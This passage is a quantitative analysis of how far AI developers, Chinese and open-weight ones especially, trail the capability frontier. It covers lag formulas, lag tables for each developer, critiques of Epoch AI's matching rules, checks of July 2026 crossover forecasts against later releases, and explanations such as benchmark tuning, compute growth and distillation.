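where the primes stand for slopes. The follower's slope today is divided by the frontier's slope at the earlier date, when the frontier had the follower's present score. The backward-looking lag therefore reacts late to a change at the top. Suppose a follower gains 10 points a year and is 12 months behind a frontier that has also been gaining 10. If the frontier now speeds up to 20, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20 over the next year, but the lag stays at 12 months throughout. Only after that does it start to grow, by half a month per month.

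Something similar may have happened in late 2026. On Globaia's chart, the best ECI score is 174, reached in November by Claude Fable 5.2. That is about six points above Epoch AI's September line, extrapolated to November. The jump doesn't change the backward-looking lag of a follower with a score of 160, so the gap in points also matters when judging whether the leaders are pulling away.

### The lags of ten developers

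The frontier line can also be used to track each company's lag from day to day. The table below does this with the September data, from 1 July 2025 to 13 August 2026. Moonshot and Z.ai enter with their first scored models, in July and September 2025. A negative lag means the company's best model was above the line, at a level the frontier was not expected to reach until later.

| Developer | Smallest lag, in months | Largest lag, in months |
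|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.3 (April 2026) | 4.0 (December 2025) |
| Anthropic | −0.4 (June 2026) | 6.5 (September 2025) |
| Google | 0.9 (November 2025) | 8.3 (August 2026) |
| xAI | 1.7 (July 2025) | 9.3 (July 2026) |
| Alibaba | 4.1 (July 2025) | 10.8 (February 2026) |
| Moonshot | 5.1 (July 2026) | 11.0 (November 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 5.6 (July 2025) | 12.5 (July 2026) |
| Meta | 5.9 (April 2026) | 18.8 (April 2026) |
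| Z.ai | 7.3 (April 2026) | 11.9 (December 2025) |
| Mistral | 9.6 (July 2025) | 19.5 (April 2026) |

Most companies' lags vary by more than five months within the period, which is more than the gap between many companies next to each other in the table. Google was less than a month behind when it released Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months behind nine months later. The day before it released its next record-setting model, Google was further behind than Moonshot. A single figure such as "xAI is nine months behind" can stop being true between July and August.

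Meta had both its largest and its smallest lag in April 2026. Llama 4 Maverick had given it a best score of 133.0 in April 2025, when it was 6.8 months behind. Meta then released no better model for almost a year, so its lag grew to 17.5 months at the end of February 2026 and 18.8 in early April. Muse Spark immediately cut the lag to 5.9 months. The long lag measured how long Meta had gone without a public success, but did not indicate what the company was about to release.

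Mistral's lag fell less, from 19.5 months to 15.1, when Mistral Medium 3.5 came out on 28 April. Mistral's peak lag may be overstated, because Epoch AI's data on open and closed models list a version of Mistral Medium from August 2025 without an ECI score, and a model without a score cannot shorten a lag. Anthropic's smallest lag is probably overstated too, because the September data leave out Mythos Preview. With that model included at its converted score of 161, Anthropic would have been 1.3 months ahead of the line in April.

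The largest lags for Meta and Mistral also depend on how the analyst treats the arrival of reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, Epoch AI's frontier jumps from 132.6, on the line for older models, to 137.3, on the line for reasoning models. Meta and Mistral's best scores, 133.0 and 135.3, fall inside that jump, so both companies are matched to that date, although a 2.3-point difference elsewhere on the line would correspond to two months.

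### First matches on the Progress Index

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting back from the day its weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that matched it on the Progress Index. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, that closed model is Claude Fable 5.1, and the lag is 64 days.

By 3 December the lag had grown from 64 days to 93, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. The EconoTimes report that K3.1 Pro matched an American model "within 93 days" is therefore misleading, because the match took 64 days. Amazon's Ergo was two days old, so its lag had grown only from 175 days to 177.

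Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October, Beijing time, according to 佘. Counting from that day shortens the model's lag to 53 days. Artificial Analysis' results page *Kimi K3.1 Pro* dates from before Moonshot released the weights, so it lists the model as proprietary. If K3 was the best open-weight model until the new weights came out, the open-weight group's lag fell from 194 days on 3 November to 64 on 4 November, although Moonshot's customers had been using the new model for a week and a half.

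Raschka also gives lags for older releases. Applying the same rule to the ECI shows how much they owe to the choice of scale:

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Lag on the Progress Index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | 33 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | 34 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | 144 days |

The lags have no clear direction on the Progress Index. On the ECI they rise from one month to nearly five, which would suggest that open models are falling behind, but three models are too few to tell. Two of the differences also come from near-ties or large gaps between the scores of frontier models. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the ECI, 0.2 points above GPT-4o. If it had scored slightly below GPT-4o, its lag would have been 71 days there too. DeepSeek-R1 scored between o1-mini (136.6) and o1 (142.7). Its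 first match on the ECI is o1, released 34 days earlier, while the 130-day lag is measured from the release of o1-mini and o1-preview.

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

### Why Epoch AI turned eight points into four months

In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. They put the average gap at 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11.

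These two numbers seem inconsistent. At 14 to 15 points a year, the frontier takes 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain 8 points. The analysis compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

This results from how Epoch AI defines a match. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the leading model was "not significantly better". To test this, it resamples the benchmark results many times, refits the ECI to each sample, and compares the open model with each earlier leader within the same sample, so that errors common to both cancel. The open model counts as matching a leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples, so it can match an earlier leader even if its capability is probably lower.

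On 28 May, the best open-weight model in the data published with the analysis was Kimi K2.6. It scored 151.6 points, 7.8 fewer than GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Strongest leader that K2.6 is allowed to match | That leader's advantage over K2.6 | First better model after it | Lag on 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| None with a higher score | – | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 points | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.5 months |
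| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.6 points | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 points | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 3.2 months |

With no allowance for error, 7.8 points correspond to 6.3 months, as the slope of the frontier would suggest. An allowance of 2.6 points is enough to bring the lag below four months. K2.6 would pass the 5% test against GPT-5.2 Pro if the difference between their scores had a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is plausible for this index.

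Epoch AI confirms that the average lag would be six months instead of four if an open model needed a strictly higher score to count as having caught up. The published four-month lag is therefore a lenient measure, but the average gap of 8 points involves no such allowance because it is the difference between the two best scores on each day.

Six months is the better central estimate. The 5% rule resolves almost every doubtful comparison in favour of the open model, so four months is closer to the shortest lag that the data allow. Under this rule, testing open models on more benchmarks could also increase their measured lag even if their capabilities were unchanged, because their scores would be more certain and they would win fewer of the resampled comparisons.

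The same leniency would shorten K3's lag. In the September data, K3 is only 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If that counts as a match, its lag starts with GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and is 2.8 months instead of 4.4.

Epoch AI has published three average lags on the ECI, each with its own rule:

| Comparison | What counts as a match | Average taken over | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | No statistically significant difference | Score levels | 3.5 months |
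| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | A win in at least 5% of samples | Days | 4 months |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | Scores within 1 point | Days | 7 months |

The evidence that the gap has changed is weak, although Epoch AI describes the 2026 gap as slightly larger than the earlier one. The 90% interval for Epoch AI's older estimate, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes the new figure. The two averages also treat waiting time differently. An average over days counts a long wait for the next open release immediately, while an average over score levels leaves it out until the release arrives, because it includes only levels that open models have already reached.

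China's seven-month gap looks much longer than the 3.5-month gap for open models over nearly the same years, although Epoch AI considers the two closely similar. Part of the difference comes from the rule for when a model counts as having caught up. An allowance of one point equals less than a month of progress on the recent frontier line, which seems to be less than the significance test allows. In the older comparison of open and closed models, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with 125 points to GPT-4's 126.

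The rest may reflect a real difference between the groups. Open-weight models include American ones, and in July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That made the open-weight lag zero until o1-mini came out that September, but it didn't shorten China's lag because Llama is American.

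## Projecting when one developer will reach or overtake another

People who ask when Moonshot will catch up with Anthropic may want either of two forecasts. One is the date when Moonshot reaches a score that Anthropic already has. The other is the date when Moonshot overtakes Anthropic, whose own scores keep rising in the meantime. If g is the present gap in points, d the follower's slope and b the leader's, the formulas are

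forward-looking lag = g / d

time to crossover = g / (d − b)

For a gap of 6 points they give:

| Follower's slope | Leader's slope | Time to reach the leader's present score | Time to crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14 | 4 months | 1.5 years |
| 16 | 14 | 4.5 months | 3 years |
| 14 | 14 | 5.1 months | never |

In all three cases, the follower needs four to five months to reach the leader's present score, but by then the leader's score has risen. In the middle row, the leader gains 5.25 points during those 4.5 months, so the follower closes less than one point of the gap.

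Crossover dates are sensitive to small errors in the slopes because they depend on a small difference between two much larger slopes. If the follower's slope is 16 and the estimate is off by one point in either direction, the forward-looking lag changes by little more than a week. But the difference in slopes becomes 1 or 3 instead of 2, which moves the crossover from three years away to six years or two.

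Real slopes have larger errors than that. For two developers with five releases each over a year, the 95% margin on the difference in slopes was 8.8 points per year. A fitted difference of 4 points per year is then compatible with a true difference from −4.8 to 12.8. The crossover is less than six months away at the upper end and never happens at the lower end, so the interval for its date has no upper limit. With nine releases each over two years, the margin is about 3 points per year, and the interval narrows to between ten months and six years.

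An average crossover date is meaningless in such cases because a few nearly parallel pairs of lines would dominate it. The probability of a crossover by a stated date is more useful. If the follower's fitted slope is 4 points per year steeper than the leader's, with a standard error of 3.6 on the difference, the follower has roughly a 70% chance of closing a 6-point gap within three years and a 15% chance of never closing it.

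On a bounded scale such as the Intelligence Index, the same formulas work if the gap and the slopes are in logits.

### The July 2026 projections

scaling01 published both kinds of forecast the day after Kimi K3's launch. The fixed target on the ECI was 161, the score that the study had derived for Claude Mythos Preview by conversion from Anthropic's in-house index.

| Forecast | Scale | Central date | 90% interval |
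|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot reaches 161 | ECI | 23 December 2026 | 7 November to 22 February |
| Z.ai reaches 161 | ECI | 31 December 2026 | 24 October to 21 April |
| China's frontier line reaches 161 | ECI | 7 March 2027 | 28 December to 18 June |
| China's line crosses America's | ECI | never | none given |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic | Intelligence Index | February 2027 | none given |
| China's line crosses America's | Intelligence Index | late 2027 | none given |

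The study counts Moonshot's lag of 8.6 months from Mythos Preview's release in April. Counting from K3's launch instead gives the time Moonshot still needed. Working back from the study's projected date of 23 December at its slope of 13.8 points a year puts Moonshot's line at about 155 on launch day. The remaining 6 points would take 0.43 years, or a little over five months.

Replacing company trend lines with national ones delays the fixed-score date by two and a half months, but it delays the crossover on the Intelligence Index by most of a year. The larger delay is expected because the crossover formula divides by the difference between two slopes.

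### Errors outside the intervals

For China's date, scaling01 drew the interval from the confidence band around the fitted line, holding Mythos Preview's score and release date fixed. The companies' intervals are narrow enough to suggest the same method. But the study's 90% interval for Mythos Preview's score runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's slope each point takes 26 days, so a target of 158 would move Moonshot's date to early October 2026 and a target of 166 would move it to early May 2027. This seven-month range is twice as wide as the published interval. If the errors in the fitted line and the target score are independent, combining them gives a range from late September 2026 to mid-May 2027.

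The target score can also change when Epoch AI refits the index. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 8.3 points behind Claude Fable 5 in Epoch AI's mid-2026 data and 10.5 points behind in the September data, although neither model had changed. At Z.ai's slope of 16.2 points a year, the refit lengthened the forward-looking lag from 6.1 months to 7.7. Mythos Preview has no public score, but the study took Fable 5's score to be 160, and Epoch AI had it at 162.5 by September. If Mythos Preview's score had also risen by 2.5 points, a line through Moonshot's six models would reach it in early March instead of late December.

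A developer reaches a score of 161 only when it releases a model, not necessarily on the day its trend line crosses 161. Moonshot's models up to K3 came out between 34 and 117 days apart. With that spacing, the average wait from a random day to the next release would be about six weeks.

A single model can also score above the trend line and reach the target before the line does, so a confidence band for the line is too narrow for forecasting a release. The published interval implies only a 5% chance of Moonshot reaching 161 before 7 November. But the line through its six models in the September data is at 158.4 on 23 October, and the standard error for a single new model on that date is 2.7 points. A model released that day would therefore have about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 161.

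None of this allows for a break in trend. scaling01 counted one clear break in about five years, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and a more debatable one when agentic models took off in November 2025. At that rate, the chance of a break between K3's launch and 23 December was 8% to 16%. scaling01 also warned that any projection depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

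### What the developers released next

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, two weeks before the interval for its ECI forecast began. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The scores of these models and of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are:

| Model | ECI | Intelligence Index, version 5 | Progress Index |
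|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | – | 32 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | 46 | 337 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 65 | 368 |

The Intelligence Index scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and from the company's announcement of version 5. The ECI score comes from Globaia's chart. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also places Fable 5.2 among the top two models on the ECI.

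To reach 161 on the ECI, K3.1 Pro would have to score 3.7 points more than K3. Moonshot's average rate of improvement would add almost exactly that much over the 99 days between the two launches, so K3.1 Pro should score close to 161 if K3's high score was not a fluke.

By the Progress Index, Moonshot arrived two months ahead of the central date. In Raschka's comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match K3.1 Pro's score of 337, so K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which scaling01 considered very close to Mythos Preview. But the Progress Index had also placed K3 closer to the frontier than the ECI did, and K3.1 Pro's gains were uneven. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that its score rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic work in a command-line terminal, but only from 47% to 52% on the expert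 questions of Humanity's Last Exam and from 23% to 25% on the physics test CritPt. A broad index such as the ECI would probably show a smaller gain. Even so, an error of two months corresponds to only 2.3 points, so the forecast looks reasonable either way.

Z.ai's forecast looked worse at first. The study projected that Z.ai would reach 161 only eight days after Moonshot, but in late October GLM-5.3 was 14 points behind K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. GLM-5.4 then scored 42, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), and by 8 December Z.ai was only 4 points behind K3.1 Pro. An analyst would have judged the forecast differently in October than six weeks later.

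Meanwhile, 161 was no longer a frontier score, since Fable 5.2 had scored 174, 13 points higher. A forecast that a follower will reach a fixed score can come true even as the follower falls further behind the leader.

The forecast that Moonshot would pass Anthropic on the Intelligence Index in February 2027 has fared badly. K3 was 3 points behind the leader in July. When K3.1 Pro came out, it scored 55 on version 4.3 of the index, 11 points more than K3 on the same version, but it was again 3 points behind the leader. Version 5 of the index widened the gap to 12 points, and the release of Fable 5.2 widened it to 19. To pass Anthropic by the end of February, Moonshot would have to gain 20 points in less than four months, even if Anthropic released nothing better.

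No one can check that forecast in its original terms, because the version of the index it used no longer exists. The gap grew by 16 points, but 9 of those came from the move to version 5.

MiniMax-M4 was the highest-scoring Chinese model on 8 December. The July projections covered two other companies, and MiniMax was not among the seven developers in the study. The model scored 47, one point more than K3.1 Pro, and ranked twelfth. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all of the top ten places. Huxiu contrasts MiniMax-M4's 18-point deficit with a Chinese deficit of 4 points in January, but the two figures come from different versions of the index. On version 5 alone, the deficit grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month.

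### What one release can show about a slope

A single new score is rarely strong evidence about a developer's slope. The line through Moonshot's six models up to K3 gives a 95% interval from 151 to 166 for a model released on 23 October, and any score in that range would be compatible with the current slope of 13.7. A score of 161 would raise the slope to about 15.1, and 155 would lower it to about 12.0. Both changes are smaller than the slope's standard error of 2.4.

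The short time between releases is the main obstacle. Slopes of 14 and 18 points a year produce scores only about one point apart after 99 days, and Moonshot's models typically scatter by 2 points around their line. After a year the projected scores would be 4 points apart, and averaging over several releases would reduce the effect of the scatter.

scaling01 wrote that future Chinese releases would show whether K3 was a real break in trend or an outlier. K3.1 Pro is an especially weak test of this because, as Franzen notes, it is K3 with further training. If K3 was an unusually successful base model, K3.1 Pro inherited that success, and a high score would not show that Moonshot can repeat it. A new base model would be a better test.

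One release can still contradict a forecast if it is far enough from the line. The line fitted to Anthropic's nine record-setting models in the September data predicts a score of 166 for 9 November, with a 95% interval from 160 to 172. Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above that interval. Its score comes from a later edition of the ECI, but refitting the index would have to account for at least 2 points of the score to bring it within the interval. A line rising 25 points a year from Mythos Preview's converted score reaches 176 on the same date, which is closer to Fable 5.2's score. This gives some support to the steep slope in the July study, which depended heavily on Mythos Preview. But a one-off jump would explain Fable 5.2's score equally well, as it would Mythos Preview's.

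### How to score developer forecasts

The fairest test of a method is to apply it repeatedly at past dates and compare its predictions with what came next:

1. Choose a cutoff date and use only the models and scores that were public by then.
2. Fit the developer's line and predict the score of its next model on that model's release date.
3. Record the error, move the cutoff past that model and repeat.
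4. Do the same with a simple rule and compare the errors.

A suitable simple rule is that the present lag persists, so a developer that is six months behind today will still be six months behind at its next release. When the frontier is a straight line, the developer gains points at the frontier's pace, starting from its latest score. No follower overtakes the leader under this rule, so anyone who forecasts a crossover should show that their method has made more accurate forecasts than this rule in the past.

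The table applies both methods to Moonshot. It sets the frontier's pace at 15.5 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate from data up to December 2025.

| Model | Actual ECI | Predicted by Moonshot's earlier line | Predicted by a constant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.0 | 151.9 | 151.7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 150.5 | 153.2 | 153.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 152.9 | 152.0 |
| Average error | | 2.7 | 2.9 |

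Moonshot's own line did slightly better, but a difference of 0.2 points over three models is not evidence that it forecasts better. Both methods' forecasts for K3 were off by more than 4 points. The test is also a little too easy, because the scores come from the September edition of the index, which Epoch AI fitted with later results. A strict test would use each edition of the index as it stood at the cutoff.

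The rule also underestimated K3.1 Pro. If K3.1 Pro had kept K3's 95-day lag on the Progress Index, it would have matched only what closed models had achieved by 1 August. It actually matched a model released a month after that date.

Forecasts with intervals need a score that rewards both accuracy and precision. For a 90% interval, the usual interval score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside, and lower is better. An interval 10 points wide that contains the result scores 10, while one 4 points wide that misses by one point scores 24. This score can be applied to Epoch AI's September forecast for the overall frontier, which gave a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.05 for 12 November. Fable 5.2, released three days before that date, landed almost exactly on the upper edge. One such result does not show that the interval is too narrow, since one result in ten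 should fall outside a 90% interval.

Forecast dates are harder to score because the outcome is known sooner when a developer arrives early. If an analyst scores only the forecasts whose target has been reached, developers will seem to arrive ahead of schedule. The analyst can avoid this by turning each date into probabilities for fixed deadlines. The study's interval for Moonshot implies a 5% chance of reaching an ECI score of 161 by 7 November, 50% by 23 December and 95% by 22 February. At each deadline, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if Moonshot has reached 161 and 0 if not. If K3.1 Pro's score turns out to be 161 or more, the penalty for the 7 November forecast is 0.90, close to the maximum of 1; otherwise it is 0.0025.

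The forecaster should record in advance the edition of the index, the target model, the release-date rule and what happens if the index changes. The score should also cover every developer in the original comparison. Among the seven in the July study, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no published date for reaching 161, yet both had models above 155 on the ECI by mid-August. Z.ai's best model was still at 152.0.

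## Why developers' lines differ

Whether a company's slope will last depends on what produced it. A line can be steep because the company's models are improving quickly. It can also be steep because the company has learned to do well on known tests, or because the index happens to favour its strengths. The main explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Effect on the lines | Where else it should show |
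|---|---|---|
| Tuning to public tests | The company's line steepens while tuning increases | Smaller gains on held-out tests of the same skill |
| Uneven skills | The slope depends on the index's mix of tests | Different slopes for different skills |
| Faster growth in computing power | The line stays steeper as long as the growth lasts | Estimates of training compute |
| Learning from rivals' outputs | The line steepens, then runs parallel to the rivals' | Weak results where rivals block outputs |
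| Easier progress for followers | The line is steep far from the frontier and flattens near it | Similar catching up by most followers |
| Rivals holding models back | The rivals' lines flatten, then jump | The dates on which rivals finished training |

### Tuning to public tests

A developer can raise its score on a public test by training on the questions or on tasks that resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a company can build many practice environments that closely mimic a benchmark's tasks and train its model in them. The model does get better at such tasks, but the gain may not carry over to other work.

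CAISI compared the two kinds of evidence in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. The suite includes two held-out benchmarks. One is PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. The other is a "semi-private" set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

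| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| PortBench (held out) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
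| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |

The top three rows account for V4 Pro's deficit. Tuning would explain two of them, but the hacking challenges come from an existing university platform, so the secrecy of the tests can't fully explain the deficit. The mathematics tests are also so easy for both models that a real difference in ability might not show up in the scores.

Software engineering gives the fairest comparison because CAISI has both a public and a held-out test for it. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, the public test, and by 34 on PortBench, the held-out one. Converting the scores to logits, which corrects for the ceiling, gives leads of 0.4 and 1.5. Tuning V4 Pro to the public test would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness in the kind of work PortBench requires.

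CAISI could be biased, since it is a US government agency judging a Chinese competitor. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not choose benchmarks based on results. It also ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA Diamond score, to rule out a faulty set-up. Committing in advance doesn't rule out a suite that favoured American strengths from the start, for example by giving cyber a fifth of the weight. But Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses a different set of benchmarks and gives a matching result. V4 Pro scored 149.7 in the mid-2026 data, almost exactly GPT-5's 150.

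All this concerns V4 Pro's level. Tuning, like any error in the scores, changes the slope of a trend line only if its effect grows from one model to the next. If tuning adds 1 point to the score of a company's first model and 5 points to the score of one released a year later, a true pace of 12 points a year looks like 16.

The forum analysis *How far behind are open models* records when a closed model first passed each score threshold on 17 benchmarks, and how many months later an open-weight model did. The thresholds are usually 5 percentage points apart. The recent gap is 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Tuning to public benchmarks may therefore make open models look about four months closer than they are, but there is little sign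 that it has steepened their trend lines, because the gap has changed in a similar way on both sets.

Even four months may be too high an estimate, because three things would exaggerate the gap on private tests. All three reasoning benchmarks are private, so a weakness in reasoning would look like tuning. Testers often use outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from Chinese developers, and faulty hosting can lower an open model's score. OpenAI, whose models are closed, had access to FrontierMath, which may have raised its scores on that benchmark.

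### Uneven skills

If two companies improve at different skills, the weights in an index can determine which company has the steeper slope, even without any tuning. Suppose company X gains 20 points a year on agentic tasks and 10 on mathematics, while company Y gains 15 on both. If the index weights the two skills equally, both companies gain 15 points a year. With 70% of the weight on agentic tasks, X gains 17 points a year and Y still gains 15. With 30% on agentic tasks, X gains only 13.

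Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for such differences in the data behind the ECI. It used principal component analysis, which combines benchmark scores into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum gives similar positive weights to most benchmarks and captures about half the variation, so it resembles general capability.

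The second sum gives positive weights to agentic tests, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights to the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest sums are all Claude models, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, are all from OpenAI. A single index that contains few agentic tests would therefore undervalue Anthropic's models.

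The second pattern is weak, since its size was only borderline compared with what random data would produce. Epoch AI still thought it fitted Anthropic's known priorities. Anthropic's investment in agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI took as slight evidence that developers have to invest in each skill separately.

Growing specialisation would affect Anthropic's slope, but in these data its specialisation apparently did not grow. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024 rank as the most Claude-like models, ahead of the Claude 4 models from 2025. The specialisation would then lower Anthropic's level on a general index but have little effect on its slope. However, the data predate the agentic models behind Anthropic's recent gains.

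Most benchmarks follow the general index closely. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the ECI uses those same benchmarks and newer models tend to do better at everything. Sorting benchmarks by subject may not separate skills well, since the median correlation was 0.68 within categories and 0.79 between them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the statistical model to four skill axes. An analyst could use scores on such axes to fit a separate developer line for each skill.

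There are several separate estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and AISI found 4 to 7 months in July. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research estimate of 5.7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap was still broadly the same in December.

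| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | simulated network attack | just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | simulated network attack | more than 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |
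| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | three simulated networks | about 4.5 months |

The last figure is the time from Mythos 5's release to K3.1 Pro's announcement. AISI considers its network results weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks. A model can also get stuck in a simulated network because it cannot sustain a long plan, even if it knows enough about security.

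Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months across all skills, or six under a strict matching rule, so they are at most slightly further behind in cyber than in general. The lag was about seven months on its furniture assembly test, which measures visual and spatial reasoning.

### Compute and know-how

If the tests are fair, a steeper line means faster growth in ability, and the next question is where that growth comes from. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separated the effect of training compute from that of know-how. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression has the form

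logit(score) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Ten times more compute adds 0.79 logits. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, and the model effect captures the remainder.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect between early 2023 and late 2024 was 0.69, which gives 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

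Developers differed by much more. Among smaller models, Microsoft was 60.5 times as efficient as a baseline group of small developers, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. The estimates for frontier companies are too imprecise to use. OpenAI's efficiency factor is about 10, but its standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.2 to about 550.

Growth in training compute contributed most to the gains among the best models. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the best models of the first and last periods, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score rose by 2.5 logits. More compute added 2.9 logits, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while model effects subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, but scaling was still the main driver when Mertens and colleagues excluded such estimates.

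These results have a consequence for trend lines that is easy to miss. A constant developer effect moves a company's line up without making it steeper. In this regression, only two things produce a slope:

logits per year = 0.79 × log₁₀(yearly growth factor of compute) + shared progress per year

Shared progress was about 0.43 logits a year. A company that triples its compute every year gains 0.8 logits a year, and one that multiplies it by ten gains 1.2. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute but the same growth rate has a parallel line 0.79 logits lower.

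If both companies increase their compute fivefold each year, each gains about 0.98 logits a year, so that deficit of 0.79 logits puts the follower 0.79/0.98 years, or about ten months, behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds a spending difference of about this size, with Anthropic spending over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Yet on the ECI, the strongest Chinese models have recently been closer to five or six months behind when released. The comparison is rough, because total spending includes experiments as well as training, but it suggests that followers make up part of the difference in other ways.

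Epoch AI attributes the steady capability gap to a compute gap that has probably not changed much. It expects American data-centre construction and export controls on chips to widen the compute gap in the near term, which would make the American lines steeper than the Chinese ones. In the longer term, smuggled or rented chips and China's own chip production could reverse this.

The regression cannot show whether one company's know-how is improving faster than another's, because it gives each developer a single effect for the whole period. Any change in a developer's know-how ends up in the model effects, which are large. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The data also exclude reasoning models and end in March 2025, so they provide little evidence about the developers' recent slopes.

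### Learning from rivals' outputs

Developer effects also include distillation, the use of stronger models as teachers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term originally meant training a model to match a teacher's full probability distribution over possible answers. Today it usually means collecting a stronger model's answers and training a weaker model to predict them.

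A company that starts distilling from a stronger teacher model should improve quickly for a while. Once it has learned most of what it can from the teacher, further gains from distillation depend on the teacher getting better. The company's line should then run roughly parallel to the teacher's and below it, unless the company adds innovations of its own. The steep slope from the first phase would therefore be a poor basis for predicting when the two lines will cross.

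In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026) repeats Anthropic's counts for each company: more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax.

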